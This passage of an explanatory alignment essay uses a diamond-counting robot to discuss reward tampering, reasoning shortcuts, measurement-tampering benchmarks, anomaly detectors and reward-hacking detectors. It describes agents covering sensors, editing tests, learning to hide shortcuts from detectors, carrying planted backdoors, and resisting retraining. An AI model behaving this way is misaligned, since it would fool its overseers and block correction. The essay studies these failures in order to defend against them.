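The threshold is 20 percent for a single round. It falls to about 2.4 percent for 10 rounds and 0.025 percent for 1,000, because the lost round matters less when the robot expects to work longer.

The analysis rests on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them lead to the experiment:

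- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, so the near hypothesis occurs to it.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias against the near hypothesis.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.

The other two assumptions concern what the agent can achieve. Cohen assumes that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that it can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it. The essay uses these two assumptions to argue that the result would be catastrophic for humans, but the first four are enough for the case of a robot that covers its own lens.

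Cohen concedes that the third assumption can fail. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably favor "reward comes from winning at chess" over a theory about the computer that stores the score, because the second theory has to describe the world outside the board. But Cohen expects useful agents to model that world, since most economic work takes place in it.

If a trained agent need not seek reward, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, it may never ask where reward comes from. Cohen replies to this objection with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use early rewards to find out what produces them. The critics answered that people manage this with prior ideas about what counts as success in a game. Cohen sees no real difference, because in both cases the player forms theories about the source of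 success and acts on them.

The reply is convincing for the video games but less convincing as a claim about every capable agent, since an agent could use that strategy in new games and a different one in familiar work. The objection also matters less for an agent programmed to infer a goal from a signal and then plan for that goal, because comparing theories of the signal is part of what it is programmed to do.

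If the signal stops after training, the agent can't run the experiment. Cohen expects it to keep some belief in both hypotheses and to act on both, putting a high number in front of the camera while also improving the world.

The essay also shows why it is hard to rely on careful labeling. Suppose people teach a machine which statements are true. It might learn that the label means "true", "a person would judge this true" or "someone pressed the key for true". A single labeling mistake would contradict the first meaning. People could avoid mistakes by labeling only obvious, familiar statements, but the machine might then learn that truth means being obvious and familiar. Likewise, if people labeled only the easiest stones at the tray, a machine could learn that "diamond" means "stones that are easy to recognize as diamonds".

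### Right answers from wrong concepts

A version of this problem can arise without a clever agent or a bad label. Neurosymbolic researchers call it a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives correct answers that obey its rules, but its concepts have the wrong meanings. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops every time. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road, because the network reports the pedestrian as a red light.

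Formal checks don't catch this. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true, but the variable may be false when a pedestrian is there.

One of their examples uses pairs of binary digits, but it also works with stones. The network is trained on pairs of stones, where each stone is either diamond or glass and each pair is labeled only "same" or "different". The rule is correct, the labels contain no errors, and the training data include every combination.

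| True pair | Label | Readings that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, diamond | Same | Diamond, diamond or glass, glass |
| Glass, glass | Same | Diamond, diamond or glass, glass |
| Diamond, glass | Different | Diamond, glass or glass, diamond |
| Glass, diamond | Different | Diamond, glass or glass, diamond |

Each of the four pairs has two acceptable readings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to read them all. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each stone separately, the only remaining shortcut is to label every diamond as glass and every piece of glass as a diamond.

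Exchanging the names is enough to ruin the planner. The robot then forecasts *N* = 0 for MAKE and *N* = 10 for GLASS, so it fills the tray with glass. It does this without covering a lens, and the glass doesn't need to look like diamond. A score based on the present forecast doesn't prevent this.

More data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, because a shortcut already fits the labels perfectly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) distinguishes shortcuts from wrong readings that fit the labels less well, which better training or more examples can remove. Shortcuts can affect more than one type of software. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), they arise whenever the rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts and training checks only the labels. The recognizer in Andreoni and colleagues' planner learns this way, so the planner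 is open to the same risk in principle.

The number of shortcuts can be very large. If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same label, that label multiplies the number of possible readings by *M* to the power *M*. For example, nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10, which gives 9⁹, or about 387 million. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a network that reads every such pair as 8 and 2, and so gets every sum right without learning to recognize the digits.

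### When do the rules fix the meaning?

Marconato and colleagues set out conditions under which a system must learn the right concepts. The true concepts must contain all the information in the image about the label. Each image must have exactly one correct set of concepts, and each set of concepts must lead to exactly one label. The reasoning step must also always be less confident about a mixture of concept sets with different labels than about at least one of those sets alone. If these conditions hold and the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts for the images in its training distribution.

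Changing the task can reduce the count to zero. For the two stones, a single labeled image of a diamond prevents the network from swapping their names, provided it processes each stone separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses the same idea for digits, with one labeled image of each. The designer could also add a second task whose rule treats the concepts differently, such as predicting whether a stone will scratch a steel plate.

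It is harder to tell from the rules alone whether they suffice. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which the rules discriminate between the concepts, yet a longer rotation of meanings still satisfies every rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that Takemura, Inoue and Nishino had earlier named the general question of when rules determine what concepts mean as the most pressing problem their work left open.

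If the data can't separate two meanings, the system can still represent its uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends spreading belief evenly over all the concepts that the data leave open, whereas a common simplifying assumption makes the network commit to one of them without evidence. Suppose the robot gives a 50 percent probability to each way of naming the stones. It then forecasts 1 diamond from MAKE and 5 from GLASS, so it still chooses GLASS. But if it can first ask for one labeled stone, it expects 6 diamonds, the average of 2 and 10. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to ask, since it expects one more diamond than if it chose GLASS without asking.

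The theorem is also limited to images that each have one correct set of concepts. A perfect picture over the lens breaks this condition, because the same image can come from a full tray or an empty one. A perfect glass stone breaks it too. Even a network that has learned the right concepts from its training images may misread other images. The guarantee therefore covers confusion between ordinary stones, but not the cases that a tampering robot would create.

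### What a hand-written schema settles

A fixed schema removes part of the difficulty. Demski's classifier must learn from examples which feature of the model's state is the goal. In the tray example, the designer writes "maximize *N*" directly, so the choice between maximizing diamonds and maximizing labels isn't left to a learning program. If the schema lists only stones and trays, it can't express a goal about User2 or a button. Arbital lists a similar idea among its possible approaches, a causal model too coarse to contain a theory of User2 within its concept of a strawberry.

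The recognizer must output a value of *N*, but it can compute that value from any pattern in the image, including patterns that the schema cannot express. If it learned from the person who mistook glass stones with the unusual cut for diamonds, it will count those stones too. Suppose a bin beside the tray holds 10 of them, and the robot can move them all onto the tray in one action. The hand-written rule correctly adds 1 to *N* for each diamond moved onto the tray, but the recognizer reports 10 diamonds in the bin. The forecast is therefore 10 for moving them and 2 for MAKE, so the robot moves the glass.

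The schema thus specifies which variable the planner maximizes, while training determines how that variable connects to the world. Freezing the recognizer after training prevents it from drifting further along the chain, but also preserves any mistake it has already learned.

Adding more variables runs into the same difficulty. If the designer adds one for a covered lens, somebody still has to teach the recognizer when it is true. A person who labels the examples from camera images will mark only the covers they notice. If a picture covering the lens is good enough to fool them, they will label it as a clear view of 10 diamonds.

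## Can tampering be detected from inside the model?

People can't label a trick they don't notice, but the robot's world model may contain the information they missed. Suppose the robot covers the lens with the sticker, puts two diamonds on the tray and then peels the sticker off. The readings after these three steps are 10, 10 and 2. If the robot puts no diamonds on the tray, the last reading is 0. To predict both outcomes, the model has to keep track of how many diamonds are on the tray while the camera can't see them. An engineer could try to find that count inside the model and compare it with the reading.

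The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The system can predict the video that would follow any plan, including one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. People want a truthful answer about whether the diamond will still be there, but the only cases they can use to train a network to answer are ones they can judge themselves. In those cases, the diamond is there exactly when a person watching the video would think it is.

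### Several measurements and a hidden truth

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means making several measurements falsely show that a desired outcome has occurred. Each case includes a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome, and the true answer, which the detector never receives in training.

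The cases are divided into a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, the situations are simple and every measurement is correct. This imitates an early stage of development, when people still understand everything the system does. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. When all the measurements indicate that the outcome occurred, the case is a real positive if it did occur and a fake positive if it didn't.

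| Dataset | Wanted outcome | Measurements | Source of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond remains in a list in a Python program | The highest shine and hardness in the list, and the list's printed description | Look-alike objects and overwritten measuring functions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in transaction records | Plans to forge the evidence |
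| Text properties | The last condition in a set of editing instructions holds | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other instructions that add similar features |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of its tests | Wrong programs that pass every test |

In the vault dataset, a "protector" and a "robber" take turns running short pieces of code. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, makes the shine function always return 5, and makes the vault's description always include a diamond. The robber then removes the real diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

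Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for easy actions and 76 for hard ones, and generated 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training cases from them. One in 10 untrusted cases is a fake positive. No AI system learned to tamper in these experiments, so the benchmark tests whether a detector can recognize tampering, not whether it still works against a system trying to avoid detection.

### How the detectors work

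Each method starts with a language model with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most train the model to predict the measurements, then add a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

There are two simple baselines. One trains the model only on trusted cases and hopes that it learns about the outcome. The other trains it to predict measurements on all cases and hopes that it is more confident when the outcome is real. Roger and colleagues compared these with several more elaborate procedures:

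- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** Collect the untrusted cases whose measurements disagree, since something has probably gone wrong there. Train a probe to tell them from trusted cases, and then apply it to cases where every measurement says yes.
- **Dirtiness probing.** Train a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group contains both real and fake ones, but the fakes may look stranger to the probe and get more extreme scores.
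- **Probing after concept erasure.** Find the direction in the model's internal activity that separates all-yes cases from the rest, and remove it. Then train a probe on trusted cases, so that it has to use some other information, which may be the true outcome.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** Keep training the model to predict each measurement on every case, but leave out the untrusted all-yes cases when training it to predict whether all measurements will say yes. The aim is to keep the link between that prediction and the real outcome without building a link from tampering.

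The main score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, Roger and colleagues trained detectors on the true answers, which an overseer wouldn't have in practice.

On the vault cases, probing for evidence scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three and concept erasure all beat the simple baselines. It is less clear how close the four methods came to the ceiling, because the paper's results section puts them well below it, while its summary table puts them close to it.

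The gains didn't carry over to every dataset. On the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling, which was nearly perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On text properties, only dirtiness probing and probing for evidence helped, and neither reached the ceiling. On function correctness, the elaborate methods did no better than the baselines. The underlying model also predicted test results poorly there, so its internal activity may have contained little that a probe could use.

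A detector needs a cutoff score. Roger and colleagues chose one for the vault without knowing the true answers, by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real positives and one for fakes. They aimed to let 5 percent of fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

Probing for evidence failed when Roger and colleagues added a statement to each story saying whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe had apparently learned "the auditor would notice something" instead of "there is tampering". Both are true of the failed attempts used to train it, but only the second is true of the successful attempts it is supposed to catch. Training a whole new model on the same examples worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

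A more skilled tamperer also produces fewer failed attempts. Suppose the tray has three instruments, and a tampering robot fools each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It fools all three in 51 percent of attempts and leaves contradictory measurements in 48 percent. If it fools each instrument with probability 0.99, only 3 percent of attempts leave a contradiction. To get more failed attempts, Roger and colleagues suggest having people tamper with only some of the instruments, or training a separate copy of the system with a weaker penalty for contradictions and running it where tampering does little harm.

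### Where does tampering begin?

One reviewer of the benchmark objected that its definition of measurement tampering doesn't clearly separate tampering from other ways of exploiting a badly specified goal. The datasets give this some support. In one function-correctness case, a program that should add two numbers returns twice the first one. It passes tests with 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, though nobody has interfered with the tests. The glass stones at the tray are also hard to classify, since the camera shows them accurately.

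Redwood's researchers concede that they have no precise definition of tampering that settles every case. They argue that detecting it is an easier form of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a supervisor whose labels are partly wrong. It is easier because the measurements would be good enough if nothing interfered with them, whereas in the general problem the supervisor may be wrong for any reason, including ignorance.

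Roger and colleagues expect two features of tampering to help a detector. Failed attempts often leave contradictory measurements, and successful attempts make the measurements agree for a different reason than usual. The researchers call this argument speculative and acknowledge that some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail.

The reviewer also doubted that people could build reliable measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues partly concede this in their discussion. A power plant's overseers can check soon afterwards whether it generated electricity, and tampering would mean something like hacking the meters. A research program may have no short-term result that shows whether it is any good. Counting diamonds on a tray is more like the power plant case, since a person can pick up the stones and test them.

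### Agreement for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection builds on the second of Redwood's two features by examining how a model arrived at a prediction. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

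Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent, 100 times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they train a model to predict the readings.

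If the model simulates the whole grid, it contains an explanation of the pattern: five cells sometimes form a glider, nothing gets in its way, and it passes A and later B. For a new pair of firings, a program can check whether those events occurred in the simulation. If they did, a glider caused the pair; otherwise, the sensors fired for some other reason, perhaps coincidence or a machine built to imitate a glider.

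A full explanation may also include rare causes. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern called an acorn accounts for the rest. ARC proposes flagging a new case if any explanation covers nearly all of the correlation in training, say 99.9 percent, but doesn't cover that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99 percent, so the detector flags every pair of sensor readings that an acorn caused.

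The same rule can flag real gliders. If a glider gun, a structure that emits gliders, sends one past both sensors, the usual explanation of where gliders come from doesn't apply. At the tray, a courier who delivers 10 real diamonds could set off the alarm because all the diamonds in the training data came from MAKE. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both firings, which would be the glider itself rather than its origin, but isn't sure this will work.

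Everything can also easily look anomalous. Suppose a new tray has a scratch that no training tray had. An explanation that covers only trays without that scratch fits all the training data but leaves out the new tray, even though the scratch has nothing to do with diamonds. ARC hopes to rule out such irrelevant conditions but describes the method only informally.

A harder question is whether a program can always tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a random smaller number *a* and checking that *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, including 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Suppose a search program uses this test to look for a prime above 100 that is divisible by 3. No such prime exists,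 but the program could return 561. Similarly, a planner that can't easily make diamonds may find a plan that produces the same readings through a different mechanism.

There are better tests than the Fermat test. If the divisor is an odd prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 only when the number itself leaves 1 or the divisor minus 1. But 67² is 4,489, which leaves 1 when divided by 561, so 561 isn't prime. ARC worries that training could produce something like the Fermat test without anyone finding the better one. The essay gives a roughly 20 percent chance that all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished well enough to rule out sensor tampering. If some tampering can't be distinguished in this way, looking more closely inside the predictor won't help.

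### How far have detectors come?

Recent detectors do very well on narrow tests, but their accuracy varies when the task or the model changes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned normal activity from easy questions answered correctly, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder ones. One method averaged 0.94 on Mistral-7B but 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to chance. Detection also became harder on most tasks when the researchers used more names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognizing specific names, such as "Alice", instead of correct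 reasoning.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters and records how each change affects its predictions on trusted examples and on the new case. If the effects rise and fall together, the predictions probably depend on the same mechanism; otherwise, the detector raises an alarm.

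The researchers tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input switches on. One model became hostile whenever a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while four detectors that used the model's internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors. But that training didn't target the new method, and the researchers planted every backdoor themselves. The method also takes more computation to run, and it needs examples in which people trust both the model's reasoning and its answers.

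Another approach is to find several meanings that fit the same labels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers that agree on labeled cases but confidently disagree on some unlabeled ones. For the tray, one classifier might learn "diamonds on the tray" and another "diamonds in the image". The method was competitive on Redwood's benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set. Someone still has to choose the classifier with the intended meaning, usually with a few correct labels from the new cases, which are hard to get if the tampering fools people too.

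Detectors of cheating in code also score highly. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a detector that learned from two models, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other to exploit its reward. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead labeled the behavior in each attempt. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, using prompts that allowed shortcuts such as editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. Their best detector combines the model's internal activity with features of the finished files. It scored 0.997 when comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem.

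The choice of labels greatly affected how well detectors recognized attempts to cheat. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65, while those trained on all attempts scored above 0.94. As in Redwood's benchmark, failed attempts are useful because they show what the behavior looks like when people can recognize it more easily.

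Despite the detector's score of 0.997, many of its alarms could be false when shortcuts are rare. It caught 99 percent of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest attempts. Without a prompt that allowed shortcuts, Qwen took them in only 0.9 percent of attempts. If the detector kept its accuracy at that rate, it would catch about 9 shortcuts in 1,000 attempts and flag about 10 honest ones, so around half of its alarms would be false. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. Versions trained without examples of test tampering scored between 0.76 and 0.82 at detecting it.

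Jiang and colleagues do not establish how often deployed coding agents cheat. They collected examples of shortcuts using prompts that allowed them, and the 0.9 percent rate comes from 4,000 attempts by one small model. Cheating is also a broader category than measurement tampering. An agent that deletes a failing test has tampered with a measurement, but one that writes the answers to the visible tests into its program has cheated without changing the tests, which correctly show that the program passes.

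### Which part of the planner holds the evidence?

To use these methods on a planner with a schema, engineers first need trusted data. At the tray, they could place stones they have tested by hand, check that nothing covers the lens, and limit the robot to actions they understand. They should include unusual but legitimate events, such as deliveries and changes in lighting, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat everything new as tampering. The untrusted data would be logs of plans the robot chose itself.

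The recognizer is a poor place to look for evidence of tampering. If the sticker produces exactly the same image as a tray of 10 diamonds, the recognizer's internal activity is also exactly the same, so no probe of it can tell the two cases apart. A real sticker might leave a blurred edge or a strange reflection, but a better one would not.

A world model has more information because its input includes the robot's actions. But it may still have learned the false rules that a sticker adds 10 diamonds and that peeling it off removes them. Engineers can test for this with a sequence in which the robot applies the sticker, makes two diamonds and peels the sticker off. The false rules predict a final reading of 0, but the actual reading is 2. If the model gets such sequences wrong, there may be nothing useful for a probe to find.

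A schema with only *N* also has no place to record a covered lens. Engineers could leave the planner's schema fixed, train a separate network to predict future images and the weight on the tray from the history of actions, and attach the probe to that network. If the schema already has a variable for a covered lens and the world model updates it correctly after each action, engineers can read that variable directly, without a probe.

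The schema's causal relations can help distinguish a real delivery of diamonds from a false reading. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a wrong measurement from a change in how one variable affects another. Suppose the reading rises from 0 to 10 diamonds. If the weight doesn't change, the reading is probably wrong. If the weight rises by the right amount for 10 diamonds, they probably arrived in an unusual way. This check can tell a delivery from a sticker but not from every decoy, because glass stones made to weigh the same as diamonds would still pass.

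### A detector in the score or a detector for review?

If a planner loses points whenever a detector flags possible tampering, it can score higher by finding tampering plans that the detector misses, just as robots trained against success classifiers found situations that the classifiers got wrong.

Suppose the detector gives each plan a suspicion between 0 and 1, and the robot scores each plan as the future reading minus *λ* times the suspicion. The detector gives an ordinary sticker 0.9 and MAKE 0.05. With *λ* = 10, STICKER scores 10 − 9 = 1 and MAKE scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot makes diamonds. But if the robot finds a better sticker with a suspicion of only 0.1, that plan scores 10 − 1 = 9. Raising *λ* doesn't solve the problem, because the better sticker beats MAKE until *λ* reaches 160. By then both scores are negative, so the robot would choose to do nothing.

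When many tricks are possible, it matters more whether the detector helps score plans or only reviews the chosen one. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that there are 50 tricks and the detector misses each with an independent probability of 5 percent. If flagged plans score 0, a robot that searches for a trick the detector misses finds one 92 percent of the time. If the detector only reviews the chosen plan and plays no part in planning, the robot has no reason to prefer tricks the detector misses, so a trick gets through 5 percent of the time.

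Review keeps this advantage only if an alarm stops the robot and a person investigates. If the robot can submit another plan after each rejection, it will eventually submit a trick that the detector misses, and the risk returns to 92 percent. Engineers can unintentionally cause the same problem by adjusting the planner until the alarms stop. Review also doesn't correct the robot's goal, so a robot that aims for a high reading still chooses a sticker, and the detector can only block the plan.

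Jiang and colleagues observed both outcomes when they trained models with detectors as penalties. One detector used only the words in the finished code. Its score on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 after 240 training steps, as the model kept taking shortcuts but stopped writing most of the comments that had revealed them. A detector based on internal activity, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts.

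The researchers also trained the model with a penalty based on detectors of its internal activity. In one set of experiments, a strong penalty reduced cheating from 82 percent of passing solutions to 3 percent, and honest passing solutions rose from 8 to 27 percent of attempts. With a weak penalty, cheating stayed at 81 percent. A passing solution earned 1 point and the weak penalty took away at most half a point, so even a shortcut that the detector was certain about earned more than an honest failure. With the strong penalty, the detector kept working throughout training, which lasted at most 360 steps. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and a planner that searches thousands of plans could find the detector's errors more quickly.

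## Which design choices keep the goal on real objects?

A detector can stop a robot from covering its lens, but the robot still prefers the plan that covers it. To change that preference, engineers have to change the robot's score, its world model, how its parts learn or how widely it searches. Unless stated otherwise, the robot below scores actions by its present forecast of *N*. Scoring this way already rules out STICKER when the model is right, so the remaining faults come from wrong models, recognizers and goals.

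### Variables for the lens, the light and the fakes

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a household robot that plans with uncertain readings, whereas planners such as SYMBOLIZER treat every reading as certain. A vision-language model answers a question about each fact, such as whether a cabinet is open, and the system records the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most likely answer, the robot keeps its existing belief about that fact. Otherwise, the system turns the probability into odds and multiplies them by the odds it already had. It then takes the smallest set of possible states whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one sequence of actions that works from every state in the set. For example, if a bowl may be inside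 a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first.

In simulated homes, this robot completed 87 percent of simple tasks, 57 percent of medium ones and 67 percent of hard ones. A planner that treated the same model's answers as certain completed 40, 21 and 0 percent.

Using probabilities doesn't by itself keep a sticker from fooling the robot. Suppose a sticker blows onto the lens, and the recognizer gives "the tray is full" a probability of 0.9 in every image. Each image multiplies the odds of a full tray by 9. If the robot started with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a delivery of 10 diamonds, it reaches 86 percent after five images, even though all five show the same sticker.

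A variable for a covered lens corrects this if the sensor model also specifies that a covered lens produces the same image whatever is on the tray. In the earlier example, a robot with this variable assigned the delivery a probability of only about 1 percent after the first image. More images would not change that probability, because they are equally likely under both explanations.

The variable also gives a learning program another way to explain a log in which STICKER raised the reading from 0 to 10. But "STICKER covers the lens" and "STICKER adds 10 diamonds" predict that reading equally well. If the robot gave them equal probability beforehand, it expects 5 diamonds from STICKER, still more than from MAKE. For the robot to choose MAKE, the designer has to make the lens rule more than four times as probable as the diamond rule, or supply other evidence. If the robot instead maximizes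 its future reading, the new variable only makes it easier for the robot to plan to use the sticker.

Azran and colleagues prove that their robot will eventually find a plan that works from the true state, on two conditions. Every fact must come into view often enough, and in every image that shows a fact, the recognizer's probability must favor the truth by some fixed margin. A sticker that fools the recognizer every time violates the second condition. The robot also stops once its belief that it has reached the goal passes the threshold, so a sticker that is there by accident could make it stop before it reaches the goal. The robot wouldn't plan to apply a sticker, though, because its hand-written rules give that action no effect on the goal.

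Adding variables also increases computation. Ten stones that may each be real or fake, a lens that may be covered and a lamp that may be on allow 2¹², or 4,096, states. The system queries the vision-language model separately about every fact, and these queries take up most of its running time. It also treats facts as independent except where the rules of the task forbid a combination. A covered lens makes all 10 stone readings wrong together, so a designer would have to specify that connection. The method does not add variables for tricks that nobody listed.

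### A scale under the tray

A sensor that the sticker doesn't affect can settle which rule is right. Let the robot give a probability of *p* = 0.3 to the rule that a sticker adds 10 real diamonds. Its forecast for STICKER is 3, so it covers the lens. Now put a scale under the tray. The scale misses 10 real diamonds 2 percent of the time and never registers weight that isn't there. The robot tries the sticker once, and the camera reports 10 diamonds while the scale shows no added weight. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

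0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.0085.

The forecast for STICKER falls to about 0.085 diamonds, and the robot goes back to MAKE. Even if the robot had started at *p* = 0.9, one trial would have lowered the forecast to about 1.5.

The result changes if the robot can also pour pebbles onto the tray. Suppose it assigns probability 0.3 to the rule that a sticker and pebbles together add 10 diamonds, and it uses pebbles that weigh as much as 10 diamonds. Both instruments now show what the false rule predicts, so the probability falls only from 0.3 to 0.296, and the forecast of 2.96 diamonds is still higher than the forecast for MAKE. A hand-written rule that pebbles remain pebbles would remove this trick. A probe that tests the stones themselves would expose it, but only until the robot found a way to deceive the probe.

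Extra sensors also make tampering harder for a robot that maximizes readings, but they don't remove its reason to tamper. If its score is the lower of the camera's count and the count implied by the weight, STICKER scores 0 and MAKE scores 2, but the sticker with pebbles scores 10. A second sensor also helps only if it fails independently of the first. If two scales each miss the diamonds 2 percent of the time, both miss them 0.04 percent of the time when their failures are independent, but 2 percent of the time when a loose cable they share causes the misses.

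### Retraining the recognizer

If a recognizer mistakes glass for diamond, engineers can retrain it on examples of the mistake. But the robot judges the retraining with its current recognizer, so it may resist for the same reason it kept its false rule about stickers. Suppose a bin supplies 10 convincing glass stones in each of five rounds, and someone empties the tray between rounds. The robot would give up as many as three rounds to block the engineers, because it expects 20 "diamonds" from the remaining two rounds and only 10 from MAKE after retraining.

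Everitt and colleagues study a gridworld where the reward function starts out wrong. It rewards the agent for collecting rocks and penalizes it for collecting diamonds, but switches to the intended goal if the agent passes a user. The agent can also step on squares that directly change the reward for rocks or diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

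An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to tamper with that function, but its later self may use a different one and undo its work. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways to plan under it.

One agent plans with the change in view. It predicts that its later self will follow whatever reward function it then has, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that its only reason to influence the function is to preserve it, on three assumptions:

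- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It carries no information about how the world will change.
- It scores the state of the world and not the future contents of the reward function.

The other agent ignores the change and plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. With the first and third assumptions alone, it has no reason to influence the reward function, so it wouldn't use even one round to block the engineers.

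The assumptions can fail in practice. If other parties can inspect the reward function, an agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that considers changes when planning may make the change to see the reaction. But if the robot ignores changes, it won't protect its recognizer from a vandal or a software fault, and it won't use a round to get an update from the engineers. The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent considers changes, even if no one made that choice deliberately. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the behavior it actually follows, take changes into account. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available behavior, may ignore them.

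A robot that accepts retraining might still steer the retraining, for example by putting convincing glass on the tray while a person labels the images. Direct learning, one of two defenses Everitt and colleagues discuss, treats the intended goal as an unknown but fixed fact and the labels as evidence about it. The robot then gains only by making the labels more informative. But the designer has to specify how labels depend on the goal, and a standard model of a rational user doesn't describe labels that the robot has corrupted. An agent can also go too far to get information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

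The alternative is to use the labels that people would have given if the robot had followed a fixed, safe policy. At the tray, that policy could be to stand still while engineers place stones they have tested by hand. Labels the robot obtained with glass would then make no difference. But the robot may also ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this approach with an agent that ignores changes to its own learning process, so that the user can switch the process off if it causes trouble.

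*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead restricts the actions of an agent that learns its goal from a reward signal. The agent predicts each action's reward once from its model of the signal, including any tampering, and once from its current beliefs about what people want. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. Suppose the robot knows that STICKER will bring a reward of 10, but thinks the designer is equally likely to want real diamonds or pictures. It then predicts 10 or 0 with equal probability from its beliefs about the goal, but 10 with certainty from its model of the signal. The rule forbids STICKER and allows MAKE, for which both predictions are 2.

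Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent maximizes the value of the world's state, as judged by its current beliefs about the goal. Without the restriction, learning a goal from the signal leads to exactly the same plans as maximizing the signal. Everitt and Hutter compare the forbidden actions to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. The proof covers a single action and a single reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered. It is still an open question how to guarantee this agreement. The rule also works only if the robot already knows what the sticker does to the signal. If the robot were equally unsure in both predictions, they would match, and it could still try the sticker as an experiment.

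### Can the schema grow without changing the goal?

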